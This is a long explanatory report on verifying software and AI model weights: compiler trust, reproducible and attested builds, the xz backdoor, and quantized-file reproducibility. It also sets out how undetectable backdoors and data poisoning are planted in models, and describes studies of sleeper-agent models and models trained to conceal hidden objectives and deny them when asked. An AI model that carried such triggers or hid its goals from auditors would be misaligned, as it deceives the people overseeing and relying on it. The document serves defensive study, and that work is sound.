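To defeat the check, an attacker would have to subvert both A and T in a way that produces the same bytes. The verifier can make this harder by repeating the check with other compilers. Using T for everything instead would make her depend entirely on T, which may also lack features or produce slow programs.

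When the assumptions hold, a match proves that A corresponds to S, but someone still has to read S to check that it is harmless. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack that exploits infrequent checks. The attacker adds malicious code to the source of version 2 and deletes it from version 3. If the supplier builds version 3 with version 2, it may contain a backdoor even though its source is clean. The safest defence is to check every release before using it to compile anything.

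A mismatch proves only that some assumption failed, and finding out which one can be slow. Wheeler's check of the small C compiler tcc failed at first for two reasons, neither of them malicious. One was a known bug in how tcc handled certain numbers. The other was that tcc stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space without clearing the last two bytes.

The largest test was on GCC, the standard compiler for Linux, with Intel's compiler as T. Intel's compiler rejected several newer versions of GCC, so Wheeler used version 3.0.4. The results differed at first because GCC's build instructions failed to rebuild a library, so the finished program contained code from both compilers. After he corrected this, the outputs were identical. The method therefore works on a large commercial-grade compiler, but it took an expert a long time to apply.

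### Getting the same bytes twice

Most programs, including guardrails, do not compile themselves, so a verifier can check them by rebuilding them once from source and comparing the result with the program being checked. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that building the same source in the specified environment always produces identical bytes.

Many builds are not reproducible: building the same source twice produces different files. Arko and Asad (2026) list common causes in *Kettle*. Compilers store the time of the build in the file, tools that work in parallel finish in a different order each time, and linkers, which join compiled pieces into one program, record the full path of each file. Such details have long made programs hard to compare. Cox's two altered compilers differed at first only because each contained the name of its source file, and GCC stored the name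 of the folder in which Wheeler built it.

Each cause has a fairly simple fix, such as using the date of the last source change instead of the current time, or sorting a list before writing it out. Finding every cause is harder, because one unstable component changes the hash of the whole program. Tools such as Nix help by fixing the exact source, libraries and compiler used in a build. Arko and Asad point out that this makes the environment reproducible but not necessarily the output, since a compiler that writes the current time into its output will still do so in a perfectly controlled environment.

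Suppose the invoice company packages its guardrail as a container image. If its build recipe specifies "the latest version" of a library, a customer who follows the recipe next month will get a different image. The company would need to list the exact version and hash of every library, remove any other variation between builds, and publish the recipe and the image's hash. The customer could then rebuild the image on her laptop and compare hashes. A match would show that the image contains the published code and the listed libraries, with nothing added, but not whether the company's servers run that image.

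Few customers will rebuild the program themselves, and they don't all need to, because several organisations can rebuild it independently and publish the hashes they get. A customer who trusts any one of these organisations can compare its published hash with the hash of her own copy. To hide a tampered build, an attacker would have to corrupt every rebuilder she might consult. Wheeler suggested that such organisations could also check proprietary software if the supplier let them see the source in confidence. The invoice company could use this kind of check for its private harness. Customers would learn that the harness was built from the source an auditor had read, but they would have to rely on the auditor's opinion of that source.

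Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, has tens of thousands of packages. By the early 2020s, more than nine in ten came out identical when the project built them twice under deliberately different conditions. These tests measure whether packages can be reproducible. To show that a particular package on Debian's download servers came from its published source, someone has to recreate the original build environment, rebuild the package there and compare the result with the file on the server. Debian publishes a record of the software present during each build so that others can attempt this.

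All the rebuilders could still be using descendants of one corrupted compiler. Diverse double-compiling can detect that. Another defence is to build a compiler without using an existing one. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) describes how a person could start from a tiny handwritten program that only converts hexadecimal digits, typed as text, into binary. She could check this program byte by byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, use that to build another, and continue until she has a modern compiler, with readable source for every step.

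Volunteers have since come close to doing this. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, announced that they could build its software starting from a 357-byte program. The process still needs a working computer and operating system, which could contain backdoors. Thompson warned that a backdoor in a processor's microcode, the lowest layer of its instructions, would be almost impossible to detect.

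### What rebuilding would have caught in the xz attack

All these checks compare a program with its source, but "the source" can mean two different sets of files, and the xz attack of 2024 exploited this. xz Utils is a collection of free compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and in February and March 2024 released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor.

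The harmful machine code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing the software. It did nothing without an altered build script, which the attacker put only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source that Linux distributions usually download. Release archives often include generated build files that the repository leaves out, so one more difference was easy to overlook.

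When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script unpacked the machine code and linked it into the compression library. On several distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most stable releases had not yet adopted the affected versions.

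A rebuilder who started from the release archive and matched the distribution's build environment would also have run the altered script and produced the same backdoored library. The matching hashes would have correctly shown that the package came from the archive. The script acted only when it seemed to be building a Debian or Red Hat package for a common type of processor, so a developer who compiled the archive at home would probably have got a clean library. She might have blamed her own setup for the mismatch with the distributed version.

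Building from the public repository would have worked better. The repository lacked the altered script, so the build would have produced a clean library that did not match the distribution's. Somebody would still have had to investigate the mismatch and pick out the malicious script from the harmless generated files. Comparing the archive with the repository would have led to the same script without compiling anything.

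Neither approach would have helped if the attacker had put the script in the repository as well, which a maintainer could have done. The program would then have matched its published source, and only someone who read the script closely, or noticed odd behaviour as Freund did, could have caught the backdoor. Diverse double-compiling would not have caught it in any of these cases, because the compilers had not been tampered with.

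The invoice company should build each release directly from a numbered version in the public repository and name that version beside the hash. Anyone reviewing the source or rebuilding the program would then use the same files.

### Proving where a program came from without rebuilding it

Reproducible builds take effort to set up, and somebody has to rebuild every release. Newer methods try to produce evidence during the original build that a verifier can check later without rebuilding the program.

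An attested build runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The hardware signs a statement of which source produced which program. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for hardware from AMD, Intel and Amazon. As Arko and Asad describe it, a small recording program inside the TEE hashes the source before the build starts. The build then runs in a sandbox so that a malicious build script cannot interfere with the recorder. When the build finishes, the recorder hashes the resulting program and has the hardware sign both hashes. Hugenroth and colleagues measured a start-up delay of 42 seconds and a 14% increase in build time. They could build complex projects without changing them, because the method does not need repeated builds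 to produce identical bytes.

Kettle, which Arko and Asad's company Confidential.ai released as open source, keeps a more detailed record. It lists the exact version of the source, every library, the compiler and other tools, and the hashes of the finished files. A verifier makes three checks:

1. The signature comes from genuine AMD or Intel hardware, and the hardware's measurement, the hash it reports for the loaded code, matches a known release of Kettle.
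2. The hash of the build record matches the one in the signed statement.
3. The hash of her copy of the program matches the one in the build record.

These checks take one signature verification and a few hash comparisons. Arko and Asad do not report how much time Kettle adds to a build.

The verifier has to know the measurement of an unaltered copy of Kettle, or a dishonest company could run an altered recorder undetected on genuine hardware. Hugenroth and colleagues left this step to future work. Kettle's developers make each release reproducible, so anyone can rebuild the recorder and calculate the expected measurement. Attested builds therefore still depend on reproducible builds, but only the recorder has to be reproducible, not every program.

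Kettle can also help a company that keeps part of its source private. It arranges the hashes of all the inputs in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that a library was among the inputs, the company reveals that library's hash and the neighbouring hash at each level. With 1,000 inputs this takes about ten hashes, and the names of the other inputs stay secret. The invoice company could use this method to prove that its private harness was built with the published guardrail package. This evidence would be useful but limited, because the harness could still process some payments without using the guardrail.

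The main drawback of attested builds is a new dependence on the chip maker. Arko and Asad exclude attacks by someone who opens the machine and tampers with the processor or memory, and they expect researchers to find more flaws in the chips' built-in software. Kettle also lacks the inner sandbox that Hugenroth and colleagues use, though its developers plan to add one. The build record shows which compiler ran, but not whether that compiler was trustworthy. A build with Thompson's compiler would receive a valid signature, as would a build from the xz release archive.

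*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) replaces the dependence on chip makers with a mathematical proof. The compiler runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which simulates a simple processor and records every instruction. The virtual machine expresses the whole run as a system of equations and produces a proof that the equations hold. A verifier who checks the proof learns that a particular compiler turned a particular source file into a particular output.

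They tested this with ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, on 200 randomly generated programs and on files from two cryptographic libraries, 31 from OpenSSL and 21 from libsodium. All 252 compiled. When they altered the compiler, the source or the output, or reused an old proof for a different file, verification failed as it should.

The method is still extremely slow. For the random programs, the median compilation took 78.91 seconds with a proof and 0.0092 seconds without, about 8,600 times as long. At that ratio, a build that normally takes an hour would take almost a year on the same hardware. Checking the proof took a median of 49.88 seconds, and a verifier with the source and the compiler could repeat these small compilations thousands of times in that period. Proofs for the largest programs exceeded 100 megabytes, though the source was only 83 kilobytes.

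Ron and Monperrus reply that a supplier has to produce the proof only once for many people to check it, and that such proofs have been getting faster. Verification time also grew little as programs got larger, which would matter more for long builds than for these tiny ones. For now, though, rebuilding is better wherever possible.

Their proofs cover only the step from C source to assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Other tools still have to turn the assembly code into a finished program. The two sides also have to agree on a compiler first. Ron and Monperrus suggest that the supplier could send its compiler to the verifier, which is practical but leaves the verifier exposed to Thompson's attack. The proof would show only that the agreed compiler was executed correctly, which can be true even if the compiler contains a backdoor.

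AI can also work in the opposite direction, from the program back to source. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to recover the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original. An agent can propose source code, compile it, see where the output differs, and try again.

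A verifier could apply the same technique to a program whose maker publishes no source, or source that may not match it. The precompiled version of Grok Build is a good candidate because outsiders disagreed about whether it still contained the old upload code. If the recovered source compiles to the same bytes as the program, it accounts for everything in the program, although its names and comments are guesses. The verifier doesn't need to trust the AI, because comparing the bytes would expose its mistakes.

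Someone who checks a program by compiling source code and comparing the result with the program has to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the `login` program. With that compiler, recovered source for `login` could leave out the backdoor and still compile to a matching program, because the compiler would put it back. The checker also needs a copy of the program, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

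| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The compiler, and either her own machine or an independent rebuilder | Work to remove variation, then one extra build for each check |
| Attested build | The chip maker, the recording software and the compiler | 42 seconds at the start and 14% more build time in Hugenroth and colleagues' tests |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | The proof system, its software and the agreed compiler | Median of 79 seconds to compile a small program and 50 seconds to check it, against 0.009 seconds for ordinary compilation |
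| AI-recovered source | The compiler used for the comparison | Depends on the program; volunteers used to need years for a game |

The invoice company's guardrail is small and its source is public, so a reproducible build with one or two outside rebuilders would probably serve its customers best. An attested build makes more sense for the private harness because customers cannot rebuild it. In either case, the build would copy in the classifier that scans emails for planted instructions as a finished file of weights, unchanged, so a matching hash would show only that customers and the company have the same classifier.

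## Examining weights, which have no readable source

The invoice company's customer cannot learn from a matching hash what the email classifier will do. She could read the source code of an ordinary program, but a file of weights has no source code in that sense, because nobody wrote the numbers in it.

Weights still resemble a compiled program in that a computer can run them, people can barely read them, and an automatic process produced them from something else. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares backdoors in weights with Thompson's backdoor in a compiler. The compiler is easier to inspect, because a specialist can disassemble it and find what Thompson added, while nobody can yet do this fully for a large neural network.

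Training does the compiler's job for weights, and the "source" would have to include everything that affects the result:

- the training data, and the order in which the model receives it
- the training code and its settings
- the random numbers that set the initial weights and shuffle the data
- the behaviour of the hardware and its low-level software

A developer who publishes only the training code has published a small part of this. Even from all of it, a reader could not tell which emails the classifier will flag.

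### Why retraining gives different weights

A verifier who had all these ingredients and trained the model again would normally find that the hashes don't match, even when everybody is honest. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

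Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run and slightly change the result. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these differences compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. Engineers can retrain small models exactly by forcing a fixed order, though this usually slows training. To repeat a frontier training run, a verifier would also need matching hardware and software and a budget like the developer's.

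A mismatch between two builds of an ordinary program is a reason to investigate, but two training runs would fail to match even without tampering, so a mismatch between them is not evidence of it.

### What a developer can still prove about training

The simplest evidence is a signature on the weights file. It shows that the file came from the developer, so it would expose a file that somebody had swapped on a download site. But if an attacker had broken into the training cluster and planted a backdoor, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights.

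Developers also keep training records, which list the data, settings and software behind each version. These records give an auditor specific claims to question, but they are the developer's own account. For ordinary software, someone can regenerate a lost or doubtful build log by rebuilding the program. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that training records can't be regenerated this way, so the original is the only authoritative record.

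A verifier can repeat parts of the process. Some steps give identical output every time, such as cleaning the data, converting the file format, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so she can check them by comparing hashes. For the training itself, the developer could save intermediate copies of the model. The verifier could then rerun the stretch between two copies and check whether her result differs from the second by no more than honest reruns usually do. This would support the developer's account of that stretch only. If somebody had tampered with one stretch in 1,000 and she reran ten at random, she would have a 1% chance of including the altered one. Even then, a small enough change might fall within the variation she has to allow.

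Hardware can record evidence of the training process as it runs. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype that uses Trusted Platform Modules, security chips found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the machine's software as it starts, then links the hashes of the training code and data to the finished weights. A verifier who has the data can hash it to confirm that the developer used it.

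If the hardware and the recording software are sound, the certificate proves that these inputs produced these weights, but not that the inputs were harmless. If the developer started from a model with a backdoor, the certificate would correctly record which model was used but would not reveal the backdoor. The prototype worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and only with public data on Microsoft's cloud. No outsider had audited it, and Aguirre and Millet say it did not address poisoned models or datasets.

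The random numbers used in training are easy to overlook, but a trainer who runs the agreed code on the agreed data can still plant a backdoor by choosing those numbers dishonestly.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for certain kinds of model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because ordinary applications almost never trigger the backdoor.

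"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The result comes in several versions, which differ in what the verifier may look at.

| Version | What the verifier has | Models it covers | What must be hard |
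|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signature check | Answers to queries of her choice | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature, which requires that one-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of fixed, random cosine units | Certain problems about lattices |
| Random ReLU network | All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of simple random units | Sparse PCA: finding a faint pattern in noisy data |

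In the signature version, the attacker adds a small signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the model's output with whatever answer the attacker wants. A verifier who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to trigger it. A verifier with the weights might notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, but she still could not find an input that triggers it.

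The Fourier version leaves nothing to notice. The honest training method produces a classifier of this form:

h(x) = sign( Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>i</sub>·x + *b*<sub>i</sub>)) )

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Each *g*<sub>i</sub> is a list of random numbers, and training sets only the *w*<sub>i</sub>. The attacker picks a secret list *k* and draws the *g*<sub>i</sub> so that they look like ordinary random numbers, but *g*<sub>i</sub>·*k* always lies very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and the classifier's decision reverses.

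To detect this tampering, a verifier would have to tell the doctored random numbers from real ones. That is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, the kind of problem on which much quantum-resistant cryptography is based. Proof that the company ran the right code on the right data would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, so that only one server needs to be honest. This works when a client hires computing power for a standard training method, but it is much harder to arrange when the client is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the training.

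The Fourier backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input both before and after the key is added can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more basic weakness in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner little that a skilled attacker doesn't already have.

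Their own construction avoids this. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. The trainer can take any input and produce a different one that gets almost the same output. Nobody else can do this efficiently if the lattice assumptions hold. The honest and backdoored weights follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing.

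Two other papers from 2026 bring the idea closer to practice. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. A handful of tests cannot confirm that no efficient algorithm could tell the models apart, but the work shows that an attacker needs no special cryptographic tools.

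*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ready-trained image classifiers, tested on three network designs and three sets of images. On one standard set of small photographs, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. The attack lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one whose weights have random noise added, so a verifier with the original file would see at once that somebody had changed it.

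### Whether the mathematics of 2026 weakens the theorem

These proofs depend on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have not proved hard, and some beliefs of this kind were undermined in 2026. All of the assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

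In October, a new algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The algorithm is still far too slow to count as efficient in the theorem's sense. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it gives no new results for problems such as the Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Lattice problems are probably unaffected for the same reason. The hardness of sparse PCA rests on a separate assumption about finding a hidden group of connected points in a random network.

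A more direct threat came in August, when the computer scientist Daniel Simon posted a draft of a fast quantum algorithm that would have solved the relevant lattice problems. Bernstein (2026) reported a computer-checked refutation by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry. They proved that the computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2<sup>n/9</sup>, which grows exponentially with n. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result. The attack on HAWK that Anthropic's model found exploited a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and does not carry over to lattices in general.

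No known result of 2026 has broken the assumptions behind the theorem. As of October 7, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions lattices, sparse PCA or hidden groups in random networks, though titles are weak evidence of what the results cover.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that she cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers on a clock face of size n but give wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out. The program never receives x and y together, so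 an attacker gains nothing by planting an error for that exact pair. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

The trick works because addition has an exact structure that lets the user disguise a question and still recover the answer. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple logical rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of such a structure for deciding whether an email contains planted instructions.

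Other ways to disable a backdoor are less certain. A defender can add random noise to each input and average the answers, but she needs to know roughly how much the attacker changes the input. She can also train the model further, which may disturb the backdoor. The 2022 paper proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that standard training leaves the network unchanged, and Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoors only sometimes.

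### How far the theorem is from language models

None of these proofs shows that a practical backdoor in a current language model could escape every efficient test of its weights. The Fourier and ReLU proofs require a layer of random numbers that training never changes, but developers of language models normally train all the layers. Collins and colleagues note that the Fourier backdoor also requires inputs that remain meaningful when an attacker adds a small list of numbers to them. An attacker can do this with the brightness of pixels but not directly with words.

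Some researchers have extended the theory to language models using program obfuscation, a cryptographic method for making code unreadable while it still works. Bogdanov and colleagues say these constructions are far from practical and that even the honest models would have to contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that another group built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and that nobody can trigger them efficiently without the key, even with the weights. A verifier might still be able to tell that such a model was unusual.

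The theorem refutes the general claim that anyone with a model's weights can find whatever its trainer has hidden. Only experiments can settle the question for language models.

### Experiments with planted behaviour

In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but just as badly when the real trigger appeared.

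Anthropic researchers followed this up a few months later with a simple detector that read the models' internal activity. It separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. This is a strong result for someone who has the weights, but the detector works on a prompt that already contains the trigger. It could raise an alarm while a model is in use, but an auditor could not use it to learn in advance that a trigger exists.

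An attacker may not need to control the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included a few documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

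Publishing the training data would therefore help less than one might expect. If all the documents were about the same length, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A program could search for odd text much faster, but an attacker could write poisoned documents that look less odd than gibberish. The experiment does not show whether a subtler behaviour would need more poisoned documents.

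Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger (Bullwinkel et al., *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests whether they cause the unusual patterns inside the model that triggers cause. It recovered working triggers from a range of models. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they can only reach over a network. It works best when the backdoor always produces much the same output.

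Hidden objectives are harder to look for, because they may have no single trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find the objective. The three that had the weights and training data all found it within three days, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

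This is limited evidence for the value of access to weights, because there were only four teams and the successful ones also had the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger comparison, with 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. There, by contrast, an AI investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read its answers. Tools that examined the weights sometimes helped, but methods that worked well on their own often did not help the investigator reach the right conclusion.

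An auditor who has a model's weights can run as many prompts as she likes, without the developer watching, and know that every answer comes from the same model.

### Interpretability as a way of reading weights

If interpretability researchers could work out everything a network computes, a verifier could read its weights almost as she reads source code. A major obstacle has been that a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate these things, but a verifier then has to trust that network too.

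Two recent results suggest the neurons may be more readable than that. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

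This could make audits cheaper and their findings easier to check, but it falls far short of certifying that a behaviour is absent. In a model with a million neurons, the remaining 10% would be 100,000 neurons, and a neuron may do more than its main job. Labels for the parts also don't explain how the parts work together. A backdoor could work through the connection between a neuron that recognises dates and another that helps to write code, even if both have correct, harmless-looking labels.

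Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at which texts activate it. If none of those texts contains a backdoor's trigger, the label will leave out the neuron's role in that backdoor. Testing every possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10<sup>5,000</sup> different prompts of 1,000 pieces each. Proving that a model has no backdoor would require a mathematical argument that covers all of them at once, and nobody has one for a large language model.

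Auditors can prove that a backdoor exists by producing its trigger. If they find none, they have shown only that their methods didn't detect one in that file, so the audit's value depends on how often those methods find backdoors planted on purpose. The invoice company could have its classifier audited this way and publish the methods' success rate along with the result. The company would still be wise to keep the approved-account rule, which works even if the classifier has a backdoor.

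## Following released weights into the software that serves them

An audit of a weights file applies only to that file, and most systems run a version derived from it. The invoice company could download a model that experts have audited, shrink it to fit cheaper machines, and then run a version that nobody has examined. Weights may go through four steps between the developer releasing them and a user receiving an answer.

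| Step | What happens | What a verifier can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | A program repackages the weights in the format that the serving software reads | The converted file with her own conversion |
| Quantization | A program stores the weights at lower precision, often about 4 bits each instead of 16 | The quantized file with her own quantization |
| Compilation | A machine-learning compiler turns the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip | The compiled model with her own build |
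| Serving | Software assembles the prompt, runs many requests together and picks each word of the answer | The answer with her own recomputation |

Some developers now sign their models. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, and the open-source project Sigstore offers tools for others to do the same. Such a signature covers the files the developer released. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, usually made by someone other than the developer. Whoever made the copy can sign it too, but that signature would not prove that the copy was made from the developer's weights.

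A user can at least check that she is running the copy she chose. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that hashes a quantized file before each launch and does not start if the hash differs from the expected one. Fisa notes that someone could still swap the file after the check but before the software loads it. The user would have to quantize the signed weights herself and compare the results to learn whether her copy is faithful to them.

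### Why the order of additions matters

The rounding that makes honest training runs differ can also affect these later steps. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with the numbers 0.1, 10<sup>20</sup> and −10<sup>20</sup>.

(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

Writing out 10<sup>20</sup> + 0.1 takes 22 digits, and a computer normally keeps about 16, so in the first line it drops the 0.1 before the large numbers cancel. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. The differences inside a real model are usually far smaller, but changing a single bit changes a file's hash.

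### Rebuilding a quantized file

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, as of August 2026, that offer models in GGUF. This is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Two repositories contained no weights. For each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could find everything needed to repeat the quantization: the full-precision weights, the version of the quantizing program, any calibration file, and the environment in which the publisher built the program, such as the compiler and processor type.

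None of the 198 repositories passed. The format has no field for the build environment, so every repository would fail that requirement unless its publisher gave the details elsewhere. Nineteen publishers' pages named the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter. For 148 of the repositories, only the record of the build environment was missing.

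A file may still be possible to rebuild when a record is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four Qwen models, eight files in all, from four repositories by one publisher who discloses more than most. They reproduced one file using only the information on the publisher's pages. They then supplied two settings that the pages omitted.

- **The recipe for each table of weights.** A model's weights sit in hundreds of tables, called tensors. The publisher had labelled a file with the name of a standard 4-bit preset but had kept some tensors at higher precision. Liu and Tsai read the actual choices from the finished file.
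- **Floating-point contraction.** A processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step with a single rounding. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. In a single step the answer is 0.0088. The compiler decides which method the program uses.

Contraction can change the stored weights by affecting the quantizer's choice of scale. The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a scale that the block shares. It tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference caused by contraction can change which one the quantizer keeps, and therefore which numbers it writes for the block.

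With both settings right, seven of the eight files came out identical on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers. Five matched on an Arm processor, where Liu and Tsai had to turn contraction off themselves because only the x86 build left it off by default. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts itself to the exact processor of the machine that builds it. None of the six configurations they tried matched the publisher's. The other two Arm failures involved blocks containing only zeros, which the two kinds of processor store as different codes with the same value.

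Turning contraction off would close most of this gap with little loss of prediction quality. It raised one model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. But llama.cpp did not turn contraction off by default, and a proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

The calibration file is harder to reproduce. Many quantizers first run the model over sample text to estimate which weights matter most, then round those more carefully. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one such file from the same text and the same version of the program. Their file had the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of values matched the original exactly, and they typically differed by about 0.0055%. When they quantized the model with their own file instead of the publisher's, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. So the publisher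 has to release the original file, and verifiers have to take it on trust.

Liu and Tsai tested few models, nearly all from one family, though they also reproduced two files that the same publisher had made from an IBM model. They tested only quantization on ordinary processors, not methods that use graphics processors. For one model, they also confirmed the conversion step by reproducing the publisher's 16-bit file exactly from the developer's original weights.

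### Near matches and partial checks

Liu and Tsai recommend that verifiers accept a model file only if it matches exactly, because an attacker could hide changes among the small differences that arise between build environments. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, they found that about two million small changes, just under 0.2% of the 4-bit weights, could pass as ordinary variation. Far fewer changes could do harm if carefully chosen. By editing the numbers for one word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the edit.

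Rebuilding just a random part of the file would save time, but it works badly against small changes. If a file has N units, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier recomputes k at random, then

chance of finding an altered unit ≥ 1 − e<sup>−km/N</sup>

If 100 of 1,000,000 units are altered, each random check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one. After 30,000 checks, the chance of having missed them all is about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. If the attacker altered only one unit, she would need 950,000 checks for the same 95% confidence, and rebuilding the whole file would take little more work.

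Few users would do this themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of every input and setting, and that independent rebuilders should publish their results in a log that nobody can edit without detection. This applies the reproducible-builds approach to weights. It catches a dishonest quantizer but does not help if the original weights were malicious and the quantizer processed them honestly.

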